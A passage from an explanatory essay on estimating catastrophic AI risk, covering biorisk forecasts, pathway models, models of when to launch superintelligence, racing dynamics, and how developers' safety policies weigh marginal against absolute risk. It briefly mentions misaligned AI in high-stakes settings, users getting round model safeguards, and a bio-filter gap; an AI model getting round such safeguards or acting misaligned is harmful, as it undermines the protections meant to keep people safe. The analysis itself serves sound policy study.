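Biology offers a fuller test, because several groups have estimated related risks and one experiment has checked an important assumption. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

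Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 superforecasters and experts after o3's result. The median forecast for 2028 was again 0.3%, rather than the yearly risk of 1.5% that the result would seem to imply. Their definition was also slightly broader, since it included outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The new group may not have heard of the result, or they may have doubted that a written test shows who can make a virus.

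In an experiment, the nonprofit Active Site put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks to attempt tasks involved in making a virus. Of those with access to both the internet and language models from mid-2025, 5.2% completed all three main tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with the internet alone. The difference could easily be due to chance. The 77 forecasters had predicted 27% with language models and 12% without. After they saw the results, their median estimate of the outbreak risk fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

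Newer models may help more. The forecasters said they would put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found a success rate of 25% with AI and 5% without. So a fivefold increase in the success rate would only roughly double the risk, presumably because an attacker also needs a motive, materials and secrecy.

The institute's first panel also considered safeguards, in a different scenario from the virology test. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept their most advanced models closed and stopped users from getting round the safeguards, and if companies that make DNA to order screened their customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would remove about nine tenths of the increase in risk. An estimate like this is more useful to a government than a bare total because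 it connects the risk to something the government can do.

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, examined a single pathway, in which one person or a very small group engineers a virus and starts an epidemic. The model has six inputs:

- how many people have each level of scientific training
- how many of them could make the virus
- how many would be stopped
- how many would try in a given year
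- how likely an attack is to become an epidemic
- how many people would die

Suppose AI enabled another 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic from such a virus would rise from 0.15% to 1.0%. The 90% ranges are very wide, from 0.02% to 1.4% without the AI's help and from 0.15% to 13% with it.

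The two studies provide a rough check on each other, since one pathway can't be more likely than all human-caused epidemics together. Righetti's 0.15% is half the panel's 0.3%, which leaves another 0.15% for laboratory accidents, governments and larger groups. However, the studies are not fully independent, because the institute helped Righetti run a survey, and their ranges are so wide that they were unlikely to conflict.

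Both studies also concern much smaller disasters than most estimates of total catastrophic risk do. A tenth of humanity is about 800 million people, which is 8,000 times the deaths in an epidemic that killed 100,000 and 80 times the ten million at the top of Righetti's range. Using either result in such a total would require an estimate of how often an epidemic would grow that large, which may be the hardest step.

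### Missing pathways, linked causes and guesses

A model can include only the pathways that somebody has thought of. SaferAI's cyberattack models leave out entirely new kinds of attack, and Murray and colleagues do not claim that their general method works for diffuse harms that build up over time, such as disruption of the job market. Gradual disempowerment would be at least as difficult to model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* maps a gradual loss of control and five other pathways step by step, but does not give probabilities. If a model's estimates are correct, the combined risk from its pathways is therefore a minimum for the total. An "other" category can represent the missing pathways, but somebody still has to guess its size.

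Links between the parts can matter as much as missing parts. Suppose that each of the four factors in SaferAI's formula has an even chance of staying the same or tripling, so that each doubles on average. If the factors are independent, the expected damage rises 16-fold. If they all depend on how good AI becomes at hacking, they either all stay the same or all triple, so the damage either stays the same or rises 81-fold, and the average rise is 41-fold. Murray and colleagues account for some of this dependence by taking all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert, so that a pessimist's high numbers stay together. Their models still assume that defenders do nothing new as attacks increase, which would make the damage estimates too high.

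A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that it would be better to ask experts to estimate the yearly damage directly. Experts can then account for profitable attacks attracting more criminals and for victims improving their security in response. SaferAI's team replied that experts find narrow questions easier and that a model shows where the risk comes from. They conceded that errors in combining the answers might cancel out the benefit, and they have not yet tested their models against real incidents.

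The commenter also noted that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they must disagree about how the steps fit together. The model's builders made that choice for them. SaferAI hopes to ask experts about both the steps and the total in future. A large gap between the total calculated from the steps and the experts' direct estimate would show that the model had left something out or that the experts hadn't thought through their overall estimate.

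### Why reports on separate models don't add up

AI developers usually assess their own models one at a time. Adding up their results would count the same would-be attackers several times, as with Alder, Birch and Cedar. If each report covered all human-caused epidemics, the sum would also count the panel's 0.3% baseline once per developer.

Adding up the parts can also underestimate the total risk. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks*, points out that several models could each fall below a developer's threshold for catastrophic risk but together exceed it. Kasirzadeh also criticises the first version of Anthropic's safety policy for counting only devastation "directly caused by an AI model", which could leave indirect disasters out of every developer's report.

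A better approach is to build one model of each pathway for the whole world and use the developers' test results as inputs. For epidemics, the most helpful AI model that an attacker can obtain matters most, whichever company made it. SaferAI's risk models for cyberattacks can already represent a mix of AI systems with different abilities. But they assume that attackers can use those systems without restriction, so a complete version would also have to estimate how often each developer's safeguards stop attackers.

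## Does AI reduce other dangers more than it adds its own?

Net risk includes the catastrophes AI prevents as well as those it causes, so a model that covered every pathway from AI to catastrophe would still be incomplete. Whether AI prevents more danger than it adds depends partly on when it arrives, because waiting can make AI safer but leaves the other dangers in place for longer.

### State risk and transition risk

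Most arguments about timing use a distinction from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. A state risk builds up for as long as people remain in a vulnerable condition. While countries keep nuclear missiles ready to launch, for instance, each year brings another chance of war. A transition risk comes from moving from one condition to another, such as by launching the first superintelligence. It depends on how well people manage the change, not on how long they waited.

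*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) points out that the same trade-off arises elsewhere. A geoengineering project might permanently reduce the danger from climate change, but it could cause a disaster if engineers botch it. Waiting gives them time to find mistakes, but the climate gets worse in the meantime.

If the first very capable AI system settles the outcome for everyone, there is only one risky transition. Otherwise, with many developers, each later system brings a further risk while the systems already in use add to the danger every year.

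### The rule for delay

Let a(T) be the transition risk if advanced AI arrives after T years, b the yearly risk from other causes before it arrives, and b′ the yearly risk afterwards. The chance of getting through the next H years without a catastrophe is then:

S(T) = e^(−bT) × (1 − a(T)) × e^(−b′(H − T))

The three factors are the chances of lasting until AI arrives, of surviving its arrival, and of lasting through the remaining years. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which changes with each extra year of delay by:

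(yearly fall in a) ÷ (1 − a) − b + b′

Delay therefore raises the chance of survival as long as:

(yearly fall in a) ÷ (1 − a) > b − b′

The left side is how much a year of safety work raises the chance of surviving the transition, as a proportion of that chance. The right side is the protection people give up by waiting another year. H no longer appears, so the rule is the same for a horizon of 50 years or 5,000, provided AI arrives within it.

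Suppose AI would carry a 10% transition risk if it arrived now, and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year. Other dangers cause a 0.2% yearly risk before AI and 0.1% afterwards. Delaying AI by a year raises the chance of surviving the transition from 90% to 91%, a relative gain of about 1.1%. The delay adds only 0.1% to the risk from other dangers, so waiting is worthwhile. It remains so for about 22 years, by which time the transition risk is just under 1%. Waiting that long raises the chance of survival from 90% to nearly 97%, after accounting for the extra risk from other dangers.

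If other dangers instead cause a 1.5% yearly risk before AI and everything else stays the same, a year's delay still gains 1.1% but now loses 1.4%, so AI should arrive at once. This is a much more dangerous world, with a 31% chance of catastrophe over 25 years even if nobody builds advanced AI. By comparison, the median expert on the LEAP panel puts the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050, including AI, at 4.2%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

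The rule compares one year with the next, so it can miss a gain that comes later. If researchers expect a breakthrough in five years, waiting five years may be worthwhile even though waiting one is not.

### How much risk would be worth taking?

Binder's model assumes that a successful superintelligence ends all other danger, so b′ is zero. If other causes carry a 0.1% yearly risk and safety improvements cut the transition risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the transition risk has fallen to about 1%. The model also implies that humanity should launch eventually, however dangerous the system is, because a yearly risk that never falls below some minimum makes extinction certain in the end. That conclusion no longer follows if such a risk remains after a successful launch, because extinction is then certain whether or not humanity launches.

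Governments and companies may accept more risk than is best for humanity, because they care especially about their own survival. On the same assumptions, a government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the transition risk fell to about 9%. Binder warns that publishing a safety technique could therefore do harm. A technique that cut the risk from 12% to 8% might persuade such a government to launch instead of waiting.

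This effect is weaker than it looks. If safety had kept improving by 10% a year without the technique, the government would have launched about three years later, at a risk of roughly 9%. Publishing the technique makes things worse only if something better would have happened in those three years, such as an international agreement to wait longer.

### Will the other dangers shrink?

Simple models often set b′ to zero, so its value is easy to overlook. If AI leaves the other dangers unchanged, b and b′ are equal, and any improvement in safety justifies waiting. If AI makes the world permanently more dangerous, waiting helps even when safety isn't improving.

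A survey described in Cremades (2026) suggests that AI may increase some of the dangers people hope it will reduce. The survey ranked emerging or neglected contributors to global catastrophe, meaning roughly the death of a quarter of humanity or severe disruption of systems such as food and energy. The integration of AI into nuclear weapons systems ranked first, and AI in bioengineering arms races ranked eighth. Five of the top 15 centred on AI. The ranking doesn't measure how much any of these adds to the risk.

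A small b′ also requires either a dominant, well-aligned system or strong shared defences, to protect people from whatever AI other developers build later.

The yearly risk before the transition, b, may change too. Weaker AI could make bioweapons easier to produce or destabilise relations between nuclear powers, which would raise b just as advanced AI came within reach. That would weaken the case for waiting at that stage, but only if the more advanced AI would bring these dangers under control.

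### An estimate from 2015

In *Differential Technological Development*, Beckstead (2015) tried to answer the question quantitatively for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The title is Bostrom's term for slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones. This strategy can change both sides of the delay rule, because better vaccines lower b and safety research lowers a, regardless of when AI arrives.

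Beckstead used estimates from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk, where the median participant gave a 19% chance of human extinction by 2100, including five percentage points from advanced AI. Beckstead spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safely developed AI would eliminate whatever remained of them. Each year sooner that AI arrives then cuts the other risks by 0.16 points. Speeding AI up by a year would therefore lower the total risk unless it raised the AI risk by more than about 3.3% of its value, for instance from 5% to 5.17%.

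In one of Beckstead's examples, 20 more years of research would halve the AI risk from 5% to 2.5%. That is an average reduction of 0.125 percentage points a year, less than the 0.16 points of risk that each year of delay adds, so developing AI sooner is slightly safer. But this assumes that research reduces the risk by the same number of points each year. If it instead cut the risk by a constant percentage each year and still halved it in 20 years, the first year would remove about 0.17 points, and waiting that year would leave the total risk almost unchanged.

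Beckstead concluded that the net effect was unclear and had little confidence in the conference's estimates. The answer depends heavily on the ratio of AI risk to other risks. If AI posed ten times as much risk as everything else combined, speeding it up by a year would be harmful once that raised AI risk by more than about 0.12% in relative terms. If AI posed a tenth as much risk as everything else, the limit would be about 12%.

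The order in which technologies arrive also matters. Beckstead imagines advanced AI arriving in 2050 and atomically precise manufacturing, a way of building things atom by atom, in 2060. Bringing AI forward to 2045 would not reduce the danger from that manufacturing, because AI would come first either way. Estimates that assume other risks are spread evenly over the century leave out such cases.

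### Growth and extinction in economic models

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises several economists' models of a similar choice between growth and safety. In Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra wealth falls as people get richer.

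A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of causing extinction. Today's consumption is 1, and welfare is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption. In the first year, growth raises welfare from 6 to 6.1, a gain of about 1.7%. This is larger than the 1% risk, so the planner continues. After 40 years, people consume 55 times as much as today and welfare is 10. Another year would add only 1%, which no longer exceeds the risk, so the planner stops. By then, the planner has accepted a 33% cumulative chance of extinction.

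If welfare is instead 7 − 1/consumption, it starts at 6 again, but no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. The planner stops after about four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 4%. The danger from AI and the first year's gain are the same in both calculations. Only the value of great wealth differs, and nobody can observe it directly because nobody has yet been 55 times as rich as people are today.

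Jones found that a planner should tolerate much more AI risk if AI reduces deaths from other causes. A one-percentage-point cut in a person's yearly chance of dying from disease can offset a one-point yearly risk to that person from AI, but it can't offset the same risk to humanity's survival, because ordinary disease doesn't threaten to end the species.

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), which he later developed with the economist Philip Trammell, gives a different reason to favour growth. It suggests that humanity is in a "time of perils", advanced enough to build weapons that could destroy it but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection. As people grow richer, they value extra consumption less and staying alive more, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth could bring that spending sooner and raise the chance of long-run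 survival, even if it made the next few years more dangerous.

For example, a perilous period of 100 years with a 0.2% yearly risk carries an 18% chance of disaster. If growth were twice as fast, the period would last 50 years. Even if the yearly risk rose to 0.3%, the chance of disaster would fall to 14%.

This reasoning applies to state risk, which accumulates the longer a dangerous period lasts. If the danger comes from the transition to superintelligence, getting there in half the time doesn't halve it, and hurrying may increase it. The argument also assumes that richer societies will spend more on safety. A company in a close race bears all the losses from slowing down to be careful, while much of the benefit goes to everyone else.

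### People now alive and future generations

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom asks when developing superintelligence would be best for people who are already alive. He compares developing it to risky surgery for a fatal heart condition. Without treatment the patient will soon die, so a dangerous operation may still be the better choice. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to cure disease and reverse ageing.

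The simplest version of the model gives the average person 40 more years without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, everyone's yearly chance of dying falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies immediately. With a probability of failure x, launching now raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. But a higher life expectancy doesn't make such a gamble attractive. Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Later versions of the model give less weight to very distant years.

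The 97% also depends on an enormous medical advance. If the average person's remaining life rose only from 40 years to 50, in line with the ten-year gain in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, life expectancy would rise only if the risk were below 20%.

Bostrom then allows the launch to be delayed while safety improves. The result is almost the same as the delay rule, but it uses each person's yearly chance of dying, about 2.5%, instead of the yearly risk to humanity. The table applies both versions to a system whose transition risk falls by 10% a year. The last column assumes that waiting carries a 0.1% yearly risk to humanity.

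| Transition risk today | Best wait for people now alive | Best wait for humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 22 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |

Launching when the risk fell to about 19% would be best for people now alive, but waiting until it fell to about 1% would be best for humanity's long-run survival. People could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about which to choose. At Bostrom's average death rate, more than 40% of people alive today would die during a 22-year wait, mostly from age and illness, while the chance that humanity had a future would rise by about seven points. Someone who gives great weight to possible future generations will think this worthwhile, and Bostrom showed in 2003 that, from their point of view, even a very long delay can be justified if it makes extinction less likely.

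Bostrom's new paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, deals only with people now alive. According to a note with the online version, he had also planned to analyse how to minimise existential risk, but left this out to keep the paper from growing even longer. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for speeding up AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Another critic, in the discussion of Bostrom's paper, expected people to quote it as vague support for acceleration whatever its caveats. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's moral standpoint as the correct one, but that it could form part of a more complex view.

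People alive today differ in how soon they would want advanced AI launched. Someone who is 85 or seriously ill has little time left, whereas a healthy 20-year-old can wait for the technology to become safer. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would bring the best launch date forward, because they tend to have less to lose and less time left. A grandparent might still prefer a later launch for a grandchild's sake.

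In the model, longer waits make sense mainly when the starting risk is high and safety improves at a moderate pace. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly, and waiting achieves little if it hardly improves at all. Bostrom also expects safety progress to be fastest just after developers have a system capable enough to launch, because they can then test that system and use it in the research. He therefore favours moving quickly until that point and then pausing, typically for months or a few years. Developers could use safety tests during the pause to decide whether to extend it.

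This plan requires someone who can pause. Bostrom notes that the leading developer could use its lead to take extra precautions, but that any lead at present is only a few months. A pause imposed by governments could last longer, but it might push the work into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Racing to the point of launch could also leave rivals so close together that none would dare to pause there.

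### What the expert panel's forecasts imply

The ninth wave of the LEAP panel comes closest to measuring net risk, because it covered catastrophes from any cause as well as those caused by AI. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that, assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median expert gives a 15% chance that some catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Without any assumption about progress, the median is 10%.

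Faster progress raises the any-cause figure by five points, but it should lower that figure if AI reduces other dangers by more than it adds. The ideal comparison would be with slow progress, but the institute's summary gives no any-cause median for that case. In the summary, the median expert puts the risk from AI at 2% and attributes roughly 30% of all catastrophic risk to AI. Dividing 2% by 30% gives an any-cause risk of about 7%, which is only a rough inference because both figures are medians.

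| Median expert's estimate by 2100 | Any cause | Caused by AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | About 7% (inferred) | 2% | About 5% |
| No assumption about progress | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Rapid progress | 15% | 10% | 5% |

The last column is a rough guide to the risk that doesn't come from AI, and it barely changes. The experts seem to expect faster progress to add danger without doing much to prevent other catastrophes. They may be wrong, and subtracting rounded medians could hide a change of a point or two.

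AI's share of catastrophic risk doesn't show whether AI reduces other dangers more than it adds its own. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert attributes about two thirds of catastrophic risk to AI. If other causes would have produced a 20% risk without AI, and AI cut this to 5% while adding 10 points of its own, the total would be about 15%. AI would account for two thirds of that, yet the world would be safer than it would have been without AI. The total and share would be the same if the other risks had been 5% all along, but then AI would have tripled the danger. Forecasts from AIRO, the institute's panel of language models, have the same limitation. They put the risk by 2100 at 19% from any cause and 12.3% from AI, but they don't show what the total would have been without AI.

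The comparison between slow and rapid progress also has weaknesses. AI still exists in the slow scenario, so the difference between the two scenarios measures the effect of faster progress, not of AI as a whole. If slow progress postpones advanced AI, some of the danger may only arrive after 2100. And the scenarios may differ in other ways. A forecaster might associate rapid progress with a bitter rivalry between the United States and China, which would make war more likely even if AI played no part in it.

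The panel's figures can still go into the delay rule as a rough check. A 5% risk from other causes by 2100 is about 0.07% a year. The check treats the experts' 5% for AI as a one-off transition risk and assumes, generously to AI, that its arrival would remove all the other dangers. A year's delay would then make a catastrophe less likely if it let people cut the risk from AI by more than about 1.3% of its value, from 5% to a little over 4.93%. If AI left the other dangers unchanged, any reduction would be enough.

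## Should a developer answer for the total risk or only for what it adds?

The delay rule treats humanity as a single decision-maker, but each developer sets its own pace. If one developer slows down to make its systems safer, a less careful rival may build the same thing a few months later. Several AI companies now consider their rivals when deciding how much risk to accept. Whether that is reasonable depends partly on how the rivals would respond.

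### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this problem. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system, and that system determines the outcome for everyone. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, equal to the chance that its system would not cause a disaster. Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins.

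A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and avoids a disaster, 1 − e if a rival does so, and 0 if there is a disaster. The number e measures enmity, from 0, where a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know one another's skill, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by a gap g. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can win only by choosing less than s − g. It will do so if it prefers that gamble to letting the leader win:

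s − g > (1 − e) × s, or s > g ÷ e

The leader therefore can't choose a safety level above g ÷ e and stay in front. If the gap is 0.3 and e is 1, the leader accepts a 70% risk of disaster, although it would accept none if it had no rival. Most of the danger exists because of the runner-up, even though the runner-up never finishes a system. Measuring each team's absolute risk would not show this effect.

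More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in skill. The table shows the model's results when enmity is at its maximum and skill is spread evenly between 0 and 2.

| Number of teams | Risk if teams know nobody's skill, including their own | Average risk if they know everyone's |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

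Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the danger increases when teams know their position in the race. A team that doesn't know its position gains only a slightly better chance of winning by giving up some safety, but a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut safety or lose.

The exact percentages mean little, since they depend on invented settings. The model also leaves out laws, agreements and differences in how much the teams want to win. Its main lesson is that a developer can raise the total risk by giving others a reason to hurry, even if it releases nothing.

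### The unilateralist's curse

Developers can make one another's mistakes more dangerous even if none of them cares about winning. When any one of several well-meaning actors can take a step that affects everybody, the one who acts tends to be the one who most overestimates the benefits. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm. Each developer estimates the effect independently, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publication would do good. With five developers, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%. If the five had to decide by majority vote, the chance of publication would be 3%.

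The curse is weaker if the developers tend to make the same mistakes. It can also work in reverse, because if every member of a group can veto a useful project, the most pessimistic member decides whether it goes ahead.

Reasoning about marginal risk makes the problem worse. One of the ten developers might correctly judge that publication is harmful, but also calculate a 79% chance that one of the other nine will publish anyway. Publishing then appears to add only about a fifth of the harm, which a modest commercial benefit could outweigh. If all ten reason this way, publication is certain, even though each knows it is a mistake.

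### How Anthropic's policy changed

Anthropic published the first company policy on catastrophic AI risk, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, the company named levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. It also made a promise about absolute risk, committing to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the safeguards were ready.

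The promise always had an exception: Anthropic could loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception to include cases where another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said that in such a case it would press the American government to regulate.

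Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (February 2026) dropped the pause commitment. It attributes the change to a collective action problem, since the overall risk depends on many developers. If one paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It still promises to keep its existing protections against people who want help with chemical or biological weapons, but it now lists security good enough to stop most state-backed thieves only as a recommendation for the industry.

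Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, has defended it in detail. According to Williams and Freund, he argues partly that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because admitting it would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Karnofsky also argues that no one can currently achieve the highest level of security, and that sufficient regulation looks unlikely.

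Critics sometimes underrate this defence. A promise that a company would break under pressure protects nobody, and it may lead the company to understate the danger. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think that openly dropping the promise was better than keeping it and then using the exception. They still see a drawback, because a real pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic considered the danger serious, whereas a report in which the company admits to high risk and then justifies going ahead will attract much less attention.

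The argument also applies only to safeguards that would put a company behind its competitors. Williams and Freund suggest several less demanding promises that Anthropic could have made without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before releasing models above a certain capability.

### What the current rules require

Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as the latest version on 2 December. It requires Anthropic to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report must assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. Anthropic has also promised to acknowledge when a model poses a significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

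Further duties apply if Anthropic decides that the risk from the whole industry is high and justifies going ahead partly by its own small contribution. It must then publish:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of its competitors
- how that comparison affected its assessment
- what benefits it expects from continuing
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and a designated safety officer approve the report. If the marginal argument plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it too.

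These rules make it harder for Anthropic to use the argument quietly, but they set no level of industry risk above which the argument becomes unacceptable. Anthropic also decides for itself whether that risk is high, and so whether the extra duties apply.

Anthropic still makes some conditional promises to delay when it comes to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is under control. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can already make such a case, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

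The difficult situation lies between these two, when several developers are close together and at least one is careless. Neither promise would then apply.

Other companies have made similar exceptions. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks considered marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Under the framework OpenAI adopted in April 2025, it could relax its safeguards if another developer released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protection. It would first have to conclude that this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it would have to announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. That last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but it still allows the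 least careful company to lead all the others to lower their standards.

Google DeepMind moved in the opposite direction during 2025. In February it said that its adoption of some protocols might depend on others adopting similar ones. In September it removed that line but kept a narrower exception that let it lower security for a model whose capabilities were not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

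### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers models that the company had in use by 15 July, including Model 2, an unreleased system somewhat more capable than anything it had released. The blogger thezvi explains in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's report discusses both absolute and marginal risk. Anthropic rated the absolute risk as low in each of the three areas it examined (misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons), so it could make its case for continuing without arguing that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's.

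Anthropic raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" in its previous report because of recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The company was also less confident about Model 2 than about earlier models, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements in capability.

"Low" can still mean a risk that most people would want to reduce. For new kinds of biological weapon, thezvi reports that Anthropic put the chance that a given group would try to make one at 1% to 10%, the chance of success at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody would then use the weapon, or release it by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplied together, these give each group a chance of between one in 200,000 and one in 500 per decade. Anthropic's overall range is one in 20,000 to one in 50, or 2%,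 per decade, which matches about ten such groups. Anthropic expects such an attack to do at least ten times as much damage as Covid-19. In thezvi's view, some of the estimates are too low, and even a 2% risk per decade would be very important to prevent.

In its February report, Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from Claude Opus 4.6 or a less capable model automating research in any field was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument with access to unpublished material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support the claim. METR was criticizing the argument, so the claim may still be true.

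METR was more favourable about the August report. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, according to the filing as quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). The day before the filing, the company had said that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold on its own.

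These statements are compatible, but they show how much judgement is involved. Anthropic and METR could examine the same models, with extensive private information, and still be unsure which side of the threshold the models were on. A company that relies on marginal risk has to make a similar judgement about other developers' models.

### Can a company know that it adds little?

Williams and colleagues break the marginal argument into three claims: the rival's model has the dangerous capability, its safeguards are weaker, and relaxing the developer's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk. Each is hard to check. Companies may exaggerate what their models can do, and they keep some safeguards secret.

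Developers also make mistakes about their own safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that for almost a year it had run exchanges with outside contractors without its filters against biological weapons, because the traffic carried a label meant for internal use. The mistake involved about 133 million exchanges and roughly 50,000 people. A company that can overlook such a gap in its own safeguards can't be very confident about a rival's.

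Even with perfect information, the third claim is true only of some dangers. It is most plausible for a determined terrorist, who will look for the least protected model and gains little from a second one. It fails for accidents, which become more common as more people use unsafe models. Suppose safeguards prevent nine out of ten serious accidents, and the industry has 100 a year. If a company with 5% of the users removes its safeguards, the total rises to 145. If the others decide safeguards have become pointless and remove theirs too, it rises to 1,000. The companies that followed would cause 19 times as many extra accidents as the one that went first. If each accident has some small chance of growing into a catastrophe, the total catastrophic risk rises with the number of accidents.

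Williams and colleagues also warn of a "boiling frog" effect, in which small increases in risk go unnoticed but accumulate. For example, AI-assisted attacks might carry a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe, and each developer might release a new model only if it raises this risk by no more than a tenth of its current level. The first release could raise the risk to 0.11%. After 24 releases, it could be about 1% a year, roughly ten times the starting level, even though every developer kept to the rule. The last release would have added less than a tenth of a percentage point.

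After each release, the new and more dangerous situation becomes the baseline for judging the next one. If the developers had instead compared every model with the original situation, and agreed not to let the risk more than double, they would have had to stop before the eighth release.

Other industries tend to use stricter comparisons. Under one European transport rule, a new system must be at least as safe as the state of the art. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

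A baseline fixed in the past, or in a world without modern AI, avoids this drift. Anthropic already uses one in part of its policy, where it defines its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons partly by what a team could have done with only the best models of 2023. That threshold doesn't move when a rival releases a dangerous model.

But a company can't use a fixed baseline to work out what its own withdrawal would achieve. In the three-developer example, Alder's marginal risk was three points compared with a world without modern AI, and zero compared with a world where Birch's model was on sale. A government deciding whether to regulate the whole industry needs the first figure, while Alder needs the second to decide whether to withdraw alone. It would be wrong, though, for Alder to offer the zero as evidence that the industry is safe, or as a reason to oppose a rule that would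 also bind Birch.

### Effects on rivals

Calculations of marginal risk usually assume that a developer's rivals would behave the same way without it. A full calculation would compare the actual world with one in which the developer had never existed, where its rivals might have behaved quite differently.

Anthropic acknowledges that it speeds up other developers. The August report, as thezvi summarises it, describes how competitors copy its models' outputs, use Claude in their own research and learn from ideas that leak out of the company. Its commercial success also attracts investment to the whole industry. In a race, these effects could matter more than anything Anthropic's own models do.

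By contrast, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a responsible company can reduce the overall risk compared with a world in which it didn't exist. Others can adopt its safety techniques, and they may have to match its standards to attract the best staff. Amodei asks people who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

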